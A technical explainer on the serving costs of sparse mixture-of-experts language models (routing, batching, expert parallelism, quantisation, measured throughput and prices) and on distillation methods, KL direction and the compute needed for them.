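Real routers don't choose experts perfectly evenly or independently. In *XShare*, Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. The formula predicts that a batch of 8 tokens will use 57 experts and a batch of 32 will use 163, and they report that their own counts were close. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which picks 8 of 128. Batches of up to 16 tokens used 49 experts on average,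 while the formula gives 82 for a full 16. Some of those batches were smaller than 16, and all the requests in a run came from the same benchmark, so their tokens probably needed similar experts. For traffic on a single subject, the formula gives something closer to an upper limit than an average.

Oncescu and colleagues also found that the time a layer took rose almost linearly with the number of experts used by the batch, so using fewer saves time. Their method lets each token keep its top few experts and fills its remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already need. It cut the time spent in sparse layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on a model with 235 billion parameters, with little or no loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) limits the number of experts a layer may fetch and looks for the set that changes the layer's output least. With either method, one user's answer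 depends partly on the other requests in the batch, which complicates testing.

Sparsity also weakens speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up decoding in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When a dense model's speed is limited by memory reads, the check adds almost no time. A sparse model may have to read more experts to check the extra tokens. With eight users, each adding three draft tokens to their one regular token, the pass contains 32 tokens. By the formula, DeepSeek-R1 would then read 163 experts per layer, compared with 57 without the draft tokens. The real increase is smaller, because Vankov and colleagues found that neighbouring draft tokens often share two to three times as many experts as unrelated tokens do.

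### When arithmetic becomes the limit

Epoch AI estimates that an H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, has to use each weight it reads on about 300 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In a sparse model, each expert has to receive that many tokens. If 6 of 384 experts are active for each token, 300 × 384/6 = 19,200 tokens have to be processed together, which during decoding means 19,200 answers in progress at once.

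A provider with 300 simultaneous users reads nearly every weight in V4-Pro at each step, yet each expert receives fewer than five tokens. A competitor with 19,200 users reads the same weights to process 64 times as many tokens. Sparse models therefore benefit far more from heavy traffic than dense ones, which stop gaining much beyond around 300 users.

Prefill reaches the threshold more easily because every token in a prompt counts toward it. A single prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each of V4-Pro's experts only about 16 tokens, but ten prompts of 2,000 tokens are enough to reach the threshold. Users also tolerate a second or so of prefill, which gives the provider time to batch enough prompts to keep the chips busy. The cost of prefill therefore depends mainly on active parameters, as does the cost of slow decoding in very large batches.

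For fast decoding, a provider instead spreads the work over more chips and serves fewer users together, so that each pass takes less time. The batch is then too small to keep the chips busy calculating but still large enough to use most experts, so the cost depends mainly on total parameters. With a single user, the chips read only the weights that one token needs. For V4-Pro, that is 12 GB of routed experts and roughly 25 GB of attention, shared experts and other parts, most of which DeepSeek stores in 8 bits.

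### The size of an equivalent dense model

In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a dense model would have to be to cost as much to serve as a mixture-of-experts model, for fast decoding with short contexts. It used GPT-4 as the reference and assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of them active, figures that OpenAI has never confirmed. It also assumed that a dense model's depth and width both grow with the cube root of its size.

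On those assumptions, GPT-4 needs as much memory reading as a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, has about the depth of one with 400 billion, and sends as much data between chips as one with 635 billion. Epoch AI gave memory half the weight and the other two a quarter each, in a geometric mean:

- 1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion parameters

That is about half of GPT-4's total, which gives a rule of thumb: an 8-way sparse model, which uses an eighth of its experts per token, costs about as much to serve as a dense model half its size. For a 4-way sparse model, the equivalent dense model is 65% of its size. The weights are a judgement about how memory and network delays compare, and they could differ on another provider's hardware.

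Epoch AI's general formula divides the total parameters by (number of experts)^0.44 / (active experts)^0.63. For V4-Pro, it gives about 360 billion parameters, seven times the active count but less than a quarter of the total. The formula wasn't designed for a model that sparse, so this figure is a guess.

Later measurements support the estimate only for moderately sized batches. For Qwen3, which has 128 experts with 8 active, the formula gives a dense equivalent of 44% of the total size. Oncescu and colleagues' batches used 38% of the experts. The two figures are reasonably close, though they measure slightly different things, since counting experts leaves out the rest of the network.

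For a single user, the rule is badly wrong. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMoE, a small sparse model that uses 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token. By the rule, it should perform like a dense model with about 3.5 billion parameters, half its total. On a laptop it wrote 114.5 tokens per second, between dense models with 1 billion parameters (127.4) and 1.5 billion (88.0). On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, it was slightly slower than the 1.5-billion model but still about 50% faster than one with 2 billion. The paper concludes that cost on such devices follows total parameters. That is true of memory, but in these tests speed was much closer to what the active parameters would predict.

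### Spreading the experts over many chips

V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 GB even with 4-bit experts, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Providers usually divide large sparse models by expert, which is called expert parallelism. On 64 chips, each chip would store 6 of the 384 experts in every layer, along with a copy of the attention weights and its users' KV caches.

In each layer, a chip first computes attention for its users' tokens. It then sends each token's list of numbers to the chips that hold its six experts, a step called dispatch. Those chips run their experts on the tokens they receive and send the results back to be added up, a step called combine. Each chip reads only its own few experts, but those experts receive tokens from all 64 chips in the group, so the threshold of 19,200 users applies to the whole group, or 300 users per chip.

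Sending tokens to experts on other chips creates network traffic. By the byte counts in *DeepSeek-V4*, each of a token's 7,168 numbers takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back, or 21.5 kilobytes per expert. With six experts in each of 61 layers, that comes to as much as 7.9 megabytes for every token the model writes. DeepSeek calculates that the network can keep up if the chip does no more than 6,144 FLOP for each byte the network can carry. A chip capable of 4.5 quadrillion FLOP per second would therefore need 732 GB per second of bandwidth.

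If the links are fast enough, the chips can send data and calculate at the same time. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups. While one group calculates, tokens for the next group arrive and results from the previous one leave. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that lacked this technique, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, uses a simpler version that splits each batch in half and processes one half while the other is in transit.

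Uneven load is harder to hide. Training balances the experts over all of the training text, but an hour of real traffic may consist largely of code or of questions in one language, which overloads the chips that hold the experts for it. vLLM counts the tokens sent to each expert over a sliding window. Without restarting the model, it periodically moves experts between chips and can keep extra copies of busy ones. Vankov and colleagues instead adjust the routing, which in their tests reduced the number of experts in use on the busiest chip from 25.6 to 8.6 with little effect on accuracy.

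All chips in the group must synchronize at every layer, so one long prompt can delay decoding for every user. Large providers therefore run prefill and decoding on separate machines and send the KV cache from the prefill machines to the decoding machines.

### Four-bit experts

In the usual 16-bit format, V4-Pro's routed experts would take up 3.1 terabytes. Storing them in 4 bits reduces this to 0.77 terabytes. Compressing only the experts is enough because they make up nearly all of the model. DeepSeek includes the rounding to 4 bits in the later stages of training so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot does the same for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Even so, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes for its weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

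Chips can read 4-bit weights in half the time of 8-bit ones, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current chips multiply them no faster. A chip therefore reaches its arithmetic limit with half as many tokens. On an H100 that would be 150 per weight instead of 300, or 9,600 users for V4-Pro. A provider needs less traffic as a result, but still a very large amount.

### Throughput and cost in practice

DeepSeek published the figures for one day of serving V3 and R1, two models of the same design, from noon on 27 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. An average of 227 servers, each with eight H800 chips (a version of the H100 with slower links, made for export to China), processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system could reuse stored results for 56% of the input. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day cost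 $87,072.

A decoding server generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or 30 cents per million tokens. A prefill server processed 73,700 tokens per second, including reused input, or 6 cents per million. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a decoding server must have been working on about 700 answers at once. DeepSeek ran decoding in units of 18 servers, so each unit would have had about 12,700 answers in progress. These models pick 8 of 256 experts, which puts the arithmetic limit at 300 × 32 = 9,600 answers, and DeepSeek evidently had enough traffic to exceed it.

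Outsiders have since reached similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, on a cluster of twelve such servers, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's users averaged almost 5,000 tokens of context, which makes each step slower. In December 2025 the vLLM team reported 2,200 tokens per second per chip on the newer H200, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests.

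SemiAnalysis, which runs the same tests on many chips, is the best independent source for current models. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB300 system, in which 72 chips share one fast network. At 50 tokens per second for each user, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a million output tokens cost 15.6 cents. Some of the tests had 21,504 requests in progress at once. The researchers credit much of the system's advantage to its network, since eight-chip servers must send expert traffic over slower links.

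A later SemiAnalysis test, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, replays sessions of coding agents on the same system and shows how much speed costs:

| Tokens per second, for each user | Requests in progress | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | about 415 | $0.008 |
| 168 | about 80 | $0.029 |
| 234 | about 2 | $0.11 |

Answers that arrive 2.3 times as fast cost 14 times as much. These prices cover all tokens, most of which are input the system has already stored, so the prices can't be compared with the 15.6 cents above. Both tests use the cost of owning the chips in very large numbers, and few operators could match that cost.

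Software also affects what each token costs. On AMD's MI355X chip, V4-Pro ran over 100 times faster 26 days after release than on the first day, and switching the experts from 8 to 4 bits gave one of the larger gains. Early software can also have bugs that corrupt the output. For over a week, Nvidia's own serving program ran V4-Pro by default with a routine written for a narrower model, and the routine produced invalid text without crashing.

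### Would a dense model of the same quality be cheaper?

None of these measurements compares a sparse model with an equally good dense one. In *The qs Inequality*, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who both work at AMD, attempt this with a cost model and conclude that dense models usually do better. They call the activation ratio s, and assume a dense model must be q times as large as the active part of a sparse model to match its quality. If a batch uses every expert, the sparse model reads all its feed-forward weights, while the dense model reads only q × s times as many. With q = 5 and DeepSeek-V3's s of 8/256, q × s is 0.156, so the sparse model reads 6.4 times as many weights as the dense one.

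In a simulation of 64 chips, the dense counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 decodes 2.1 times as fast as the sparse model at a context of 1,000 tokens, 5.3 times as fast at 16,000 and 4.5 times as fast at 128,000. Long contexts hurt the sparse model because KV caches fill the memory, which limits how many users can be served at once and so how many tokens reach each expert. At 128,000 tokens, only 244 users fit, and each expert gets fewer than eight tokens.

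The direction of this result is plausible for medium batches, but its size depends on generous assumptions about the dense model. The value of q comes from older pairs of models, which gave 3.7 and 5.3, while Tian and colleagues' newer pair suggests about 7. Multiplying q by 8/256 also understates how much of DeepSeek-V3 is active, because attention and the shared expert process every token. The formula gives the dense model about 105 billion parameters, but five times V3's 37 billion active parameters would be 185 billion, and seven times would be 259 billion. At 259 billion, the sparse model would read 2.6 times as much as the dense one, rather than 6.4 times as much.

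At short contexts, the sparse model's disadvantage in the simulation comes entirely from network traffic, which takes 17 times as long as the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek measured V4 and found that traffic took less time than arithmetic and could run at the same time without adding delay. By Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's numbers, the sparse model would be about three times as fast as the dense one without the traffic.

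### Three operators

V4-Flash is small enough to compare with a dense model at several levels of traffic. It has 13 billion active parameters, so if the sevenfold advantage holds, a dense model would need 91 billion to match it. The table shows how long each model takes to write one token for every user, measured in the gigabytes the chips could read in that time. It assumes the H100's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, even routing, and 4-bit weights for the dense model and the routed experts. It leaves out KV caches and network traffic.

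| Users decoding at once | V4-Flash | Dense model, 91 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 46 |
| 14 | 46 | 46 |
| 64 | 115 | 46 |
| 500 | 149 | 152 |
| 2,000 | 182 | 607 |

The sparse model is faster with very few users or very many, and the dense model is faster in between. The crossing points are rough estimates, and the lower one is probably above 14 because real batches use fewer experts than the formula predicts.

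A large API provider (the bottom row of the table) has enough traffic to fill the experts and can afford the fast networks that connect them, so it should choose the sparse model. The main problem is long contexts, which limit how many users fit in memory. DeepSeek has reduced this problem by making V4-Pro's cache a tenth the size of V3.2's at a million tokens.

The choice between a sparse and a dense model is hardest for a company with one server of eight H100s and a few dozen simultaneous users. The server has 640 GB of memory, enough for V4-Flash at about 145 GB but not for V4-Pro. At 64 users, a dense model of equal quality would decode more than twice as fast as V4-Flash. But it would do seven times as much arithmetic in prefill, which matters if employees mostly submit long documents and want short answers. Such a dense model also may not be available, since many of the strongest open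 models are sparse. The company should test the candidates under the load of its busiest hour, because a test with a single user would favour the sparse model.

On a laptop there is only one user, so the sparse model is faster if it fits in memory. Apple compared several models on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory. A sparse Qwen model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters began answering a prompt of 4,096 tokens in under 3 seconds, while a dense one with 14 billion parameters took just under 10 seconds. But the sparse model needed 17.3 GB of memory, compared with 9.2 GB for the dense one.

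The advantage of sparse models grows with more memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters reads about 40 GB per token even at 4 bits, which limits it to 8 to 12 tokens per second on a top 2024 laptop, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B avoids that limit because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. By May 2026, the strongest open model in the comparison was V4-Flash, with many of its weights compressed to about two bits.

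On a machine with little memory, a small dense model is the safer choice. When Alfarizy and colleagues ran OLMoE on a Jetson, it filled all 8 GB of memory and spilled into swap space. It used 2.1 times as much energy per token as the dense model with 1 billion parameters, which needed less than 2 GB.

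## Distilling a model: choosing the method and deciding whether it pays

A machine with little memory needs a small model, and distillation is one way to make a small model more capable. Developers also use distillation to combine several large models into one. In both cases, the choice of method depends largely on what information they can get from the teacher. They also have to decide whether the student is worth the cost of running the teacher, and sometimes of training the teacher too.

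### Three methods and the access each one needs

In the table, p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. The letter a stands for any token in the vocabulary, and y for the token that appears in the text.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher must supply | Loss or penalty at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Its probability for every token in the vocabulary | −Σ q(a) × log p(a) |
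| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The text | −log p(y) |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Its probability for each token the student wrote | log p(y) − log q(y) |

Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities gives it the most information per token. This requires the teacher's weights, or a service that returns all of its probabilities, and normally both models must share a vocabulary. The text can come from any source, so the teacher only has to process existing text, which is much faster than generating it. The method suits pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

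If the developer has only the teacher's text, the student trains on it as it would on any other text. This requires only API access, so a company can distil a competitor's model this way without permission. Averaged over many samples, the student learns the same distribution as with the first method, because the teacher generates each token in proportion to its probability. Each token carries less information, but the text can include complete reasoning traces, so this method works well for teaching the student a new approach.

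With both of these methods, the student learns only from text it didn't write. When it later generates its own text, an early mistake can lead to a situation that never came up in training. If there is a 1% chance of this at each step, there is a 63% chance of it happening within 100 steps. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result on imitation learning in which the combined effect of small errors can, at worst, grow with the square of the length of the text.

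On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher then computes how probable each token in the student's answer was. If the student gave a token more probability than the teacher did, training penalizes that token and makes it less likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes an example about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

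The teacher needs only one pass over each finished answer, and the cheaper student generates all the text. But the developer needs a teacher that can score text it didn't generate, so an API that returns only generated text won't work. The method also works poorly if the student almost never writes anything useful, because the teacher can only score what the student produces.

### Forward and reverse KL

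The methods also differ in how they measure the distance between the two models. There are two versions of KL divergence:

- forward KL = Σ q(a) × log (q(a) / p(a))
- reverse KL = Σ p(a) × log (p(a) / q(a))

The loss for matching probabilities equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL, which equals the penalty in the table averaged over the tokens the student might write.

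Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Neither of these students matches it:

| Student | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for student A because it weights each error by the teacher's probability. Student B gives almost no probability to the second token, which the teacher generates about half the time, and that term alone adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02) = 1.57. Reverse KL is lower for student B because it weights errors by the student's probability. Student A generates the bad third token a third of the time, which adds 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.02) = 0.93. B's low probability on the second token has little effect on reverse KL because B rarely generates that token.

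A student that is too small to copy the teacher exactly will therefore tend towards A under forward KL, covering all the good answers and some bad ones. Under reverse KL it will tend towards B, with one reliable answer and little variety.

The example also shows why on-policy training can be noisy. If student A writes one token, its penalty is −0.37, −0.40 or 2.80, depending on the token. The average is the correct 0.67, but a single sample may be far off. Student B would get a strong push towards the second token if it wrote it, but it does so only once in fifty tries. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students often gave too little probability to the teacher's alternatives at the positions where the two models disagreed most. It proposes keeping reverse KL everywhere and adding forward KL at those positions.

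To save memory, many developers compare only the k most probable tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that forward KL needs the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL needs the student's. This shortcut can hide serious errors. If a developer keeps the teacher's top two tokens and rescales each model's probabilities for them to sum to one, student A has 0.51 and 0.49 against the teacher's 0.50 and 0.50. Student A then looks almost perfect, even though it writes the bad token a third of the time. Combining the probabilities of all the remaining tokens into a single "other" entry would reveal the problem.

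Evidence on which version works better is mixed. In one set of matched mathematics experiments that Song and Zheng describe, reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average, but the students' answers also became less varied and, in one setting, much longer. Tang and Yang (2026), also cited in the survey, tested the direction of the KL separately from the source of the text. In their artificial tasks, forward KL was better at passing on facts regardless of the text's source, and student-written text was better for tasks with several steps regardless of the KL direction.

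This suggests training the student on the teacher's text first, to teach it what it lacks, and then switching to on-policy distillation. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this order with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A student first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers ended up clearly better than one that went straight to on-policy training, and the gap never closed.

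### How DeepSeek merged its specialists

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to finish its V4 models, in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the procedure:

1. Take the base model and train a copy on good examples from one field, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or following instructions.
2. Improve that copy with reinforcement learning, using rewards designed for the field. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.
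3. Let a single student write answers to prompts from all the fields, and train it to minimize Σ w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher i), where w_i is the weight of each teacher. More than ten specialists served as teachers.

The student is meant to learn mathematics from the mathematics specialist and programming from the programming specialist. Distillation leaves DeepSeek with one model to serve instead of more than ten, but the student is no smaller than the specialists because it starts from the same base model as they do.

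DeepSeek compares the teacher and student across the whole vocabulary at each position, because it found that estimates from a single token were noisy and often made training unstable. But when Li and colleagues tested a student of 1.5 billion parameters, scoring one sampled token worked about as well as scoring the top 4, 16 or 64. They used one teacher and only mathematics problems, so DeepSeek's experience is probably the better guide for a very large model with many teachers.

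Storing probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take too much space. DeepSeek instead stores the list of numbers that enters the teacher's last matrix, and recomputes the probabilities from it when the student needs them. For V4-Pro, this list has 7,168 numbers, so it takes at most about a fourteenth of the space. The training program also sorts the examples by teacher, so it needs to keep only one teacher's last matrix in a chip's memory at a time.

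Interruptions can also bias training. DeepSeek's cluster may stop a job at any time to make room for a more urgent one. If the system then restarted unfinished answers from the beginning, short answers would be completed more often than long ones, and the student would learn to write too briefly. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the student writes it and resumes from the last one saved.

In a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2026), which Song and Zheng summarize, on-policy distillation, averaging the specialists' weights, and training one model on everything with pooled reinforcement learning all reached similar average scores. On individual tests, the distilled model stayed closest to its specialists, while the others lost more of the improvement in following instructions. Merging took less than a fifth of the compute used for reinforcement learning in each field, but including the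 specialists' training brought the total to 1.14 to 1.19 times as much. The case for DeepSeek's method therefore rests more on keeping each skill than on saving compute.

A field with short answers can still be underrepresented in training. Gao and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, found that instruction following made up about a fifth of the prompts in such a mixture but only 1% of the tokens that the teachers scored, because answers in mathematics and programming were much longer. Counting each field's tokens as well as its prompts would reveal this early.

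### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A developer with a small model and a strong teacher could also train the small model with reinforcement learning instead of distilling the teacher. DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the distilled version had no reinforcement learning and was trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The other version had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science.

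| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher on every test. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, which needed reinforcement learning on a much larger model, and DeepSeek notes that going beyond existing abilities may still require such training. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the result, since *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used the same Qwen base model and R1's answers to only 920 contest problems.

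Distillation can also add abilities the student lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) counted how many problems a model solved in at least one of k attempts. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored well above its base model at every k. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, by contrast, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. That conclusion comes from fairly small training runs in early 2025 and may not apply to the much larger runs since.

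Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to search for a good approach. It writes a long answer and learns little more than whether it was right. A teacher that has already found a good approach can give feedback on each token. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Because it also used shorter answers and smaller batches, its training took 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

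In its main experiment, Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had trained on 400,000 answers from another model and scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company compared two ways of reaching 70%:

| Method | Score | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written text, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

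On-policy distillation took about a ninth of the compute needed to train on the teacher's text if that text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write it. Both ratios depend on an extrapolation because nobody did the larger training run on text. The compute estimates also assume a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but the company used one with 8 billion, which worked slightly better.

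Alibaba's results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Thinking Machines set out to reproduce, involve no extrapolation. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one chip). On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 in 1,800 GPU hours, though Song and Zheng point out that this total excludes the compute needed to build the teacher model.

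But higher scores after distillation don't prove that the student learned from the teacher. In an experiment described in the survey, Ding and Zhang (2026) penalized only the 20% of tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability. This worked as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. They then removed the teacher's influence by replacing its scores for those tokens with a fixed penalty, and the student still improved about as much. In that setup, the benefit came from discouraging unlikely tokens. The result may not apply when the loss covers the whole vocabulary, but the same check is worth running before crediting a teacher with an improvement.

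### When distillation beats ordinary training

Experience with distillation in pretraining is contradictory. Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Minitron models did better with it, while another group found that it made its models worse. Busbridge and colleagues tried to explain such differences with a formula for the student's loss. They based it on models trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text:

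- L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃ is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experimental results. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term that shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

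The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss, and cheaper to run.

Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain budget. This is because a model trained the ordinary way can keep improving until its size limits it, while a distilled student also depends on having exactly the right teacher. Distillation has no advantage if the developer has to train the teacher just for that student.

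An experiment in Song and Zheng's survey compared ordinary pretraining with an online distillation method called MiniLLM, using the same total compute for each. Running the teacher used so much of MiniLLM's share that it completed fewer training steps, and it did worse on average for all three student sizes. Using the teacher beforehand to select good training text did better than ordinary pretraining, although the comparison didn't count the compute used for that selection.

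### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

In the formula, a better teacher lowers L_T but increases the shortfall, because its probabilities are harder for the student to match. If the teacher's loss falls by 0.10 and the shortfall grows by 0.12, the student's loss rises by 0.02. This effect is called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a student of fixed size and training length, better teachers improved the student at first and then made it worse.

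The gap between teacher and student is in their ability to learn, which depends on more than size. A student that trains on more tokens can benefit from a stronger teacher, so a developer who sees the problem can train the student longer or choose a weaker teacher. In some of the experiments, students outperformed their teachers.

On-policy distillation can fail with a stronger teacher for another reason. Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, itself a distilled version of R1, with two teachers that had similar math scores. One teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and it helped the student close more than 80% of the gap between their scores. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same R1 series. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve at all when trained with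 it.

They then reversed the roles and made the improved 1.5-billion model the student. When its teacher was its own earlier version, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. With the higher-scoring 7-billion model as teacher, it fell back to almost exactly the same level. Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation copies the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not it is better than the student's. The two R1 models had learned from the same data and reasoned alike, so the student could learn nothing new from the larger one.

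These findings fit with those of Busbridge and colleagues, who found that a teacher's loss was enough to describe it when all the models had the same design and learned from the same kind of text. Developers choosing among finished models from different companies can't rely on one number, and a short trial run with each candidate is safer than picking the one with the highest benchmark score. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues also found no setup that was best for every student and task. The teacher's guidance was more useful on answers the student got wrong than on those it got right.

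### Working out the compute

Busbridge and colleagues add up the cost of training the student, running the teacher and, where necessary, training the teacher. They use a slightly longer formula for small models, but the approximations of 6 × N × D FLOP for training and 2 × N × D for reading are close enough here. Take a student with 3 billion parameters, a dense teacher with 30 billion, and one trillion tokens of existing text:

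- training the student: 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP
- running the teacher: 2 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, and more than three quarters of it goes to the teacher. With the same compute, the developer could train the student in the ordinary way on 4.3 trillion tokens, so distillation has to beat ordinary training on that many tokens rather than on one trillion.

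A sparse teacher would reduce the compute needed. With the sevenfold advantage that Tian and colleagues measured, it would need only about 4.3 billion active parameters instead of 30 billion. The developer can also reduce the compute per student by storing the teacher's outputs and reusing them for several students. If no teacher exists, training one with 30 billion parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter adds 6 × 30 billion × 600 billion = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP.

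| Arrangement | Teacher's share, per student (10²² FLOP) | Total (10²² FLOP) | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Dense teacher | 6.0 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Sparse teacher | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Dense teacher, outputs stored for five students | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Sparse teacher, outputs stored for five students | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Dense teacher that must first be trained, one student | 16.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

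The last row shows why training a large teacher for a single small student isn't worthwhile. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher at large budgets was only slightly larger than the student.

Storing the teacher's output probabilities also takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the outputs for a trillion tokens would fill 200 petabytes. Keeping only the top 16 tokens at each position, at about five bytes each, reduces this to 80 terabytes, but risks hiding errors among the tokens left out. Text generated by the teacher takes far less space than either. Generating it takes the same 6 × 10²² FLOP as reading it, but much more time on the chips, because decoding is much slower than prefill.

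On-policy distillation late in training needs far less compute because it uses so few tokens. For each token, Thinking Machines counts 8 FLOP per student parameter, two to generate the token and six to learn from it, and two per teacher parameter to score it. The student has 8 billion parameters and the teacher has 32 billion, so each uses 64 billion FLOP per token, which is why their totals in the earlier table are nearly equal. Those totals imply about 1.3 billion tokens in all. Our 30-billion-parameter teacher could score that many with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a seven-hundredth of the compute it needs for the trillion tokens.

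Generating the student's answers often takes the larger share of computing time at this stage. Song and Zheng cite a method that starts with short pieces of each answer and lengthens them as training proceeds. It cut the time for one 8-billion-parameter student from 148 hours to 53, with accuracy within half a point. Storing the teacher's scores is also less simple here, because the student changes during training and would no longer write the stored answers. Old answers can still be useful, though. One study in the survey kept the original answers and teacher scores, updated only the student's side of the calculation, and got better results than with fresh answers for most pairs of models.

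### Signs of failure

A student can learn the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, a problem researchers first described in 2023. The training loss doesn't reliably reveal this problem. Ma (2026), cited by Song and Zheng, found that teacher and student gave similar probabilities to most tokens even in wrong answers. In the frying-pan example, a few tokens lead the reasoning astray, and everything after them is fluent and predictable. Developers therefore need to test the student regularly on new problems with answers they can check. If the loss keeps falling while the score on those problems stays flat, the student is probably learning style.

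Li and colleagues found an earlier warning sign. At each position, they compared the student's 16 most probable tokens with the teacher's. In successful runs, the share that appeared on both lists rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed runs it stayed nearly flat from the start. A developer who tracks this share can stop a bad run early. The share doesn't measure how good the teacher is, though, because a student can also move closer to a worse model.

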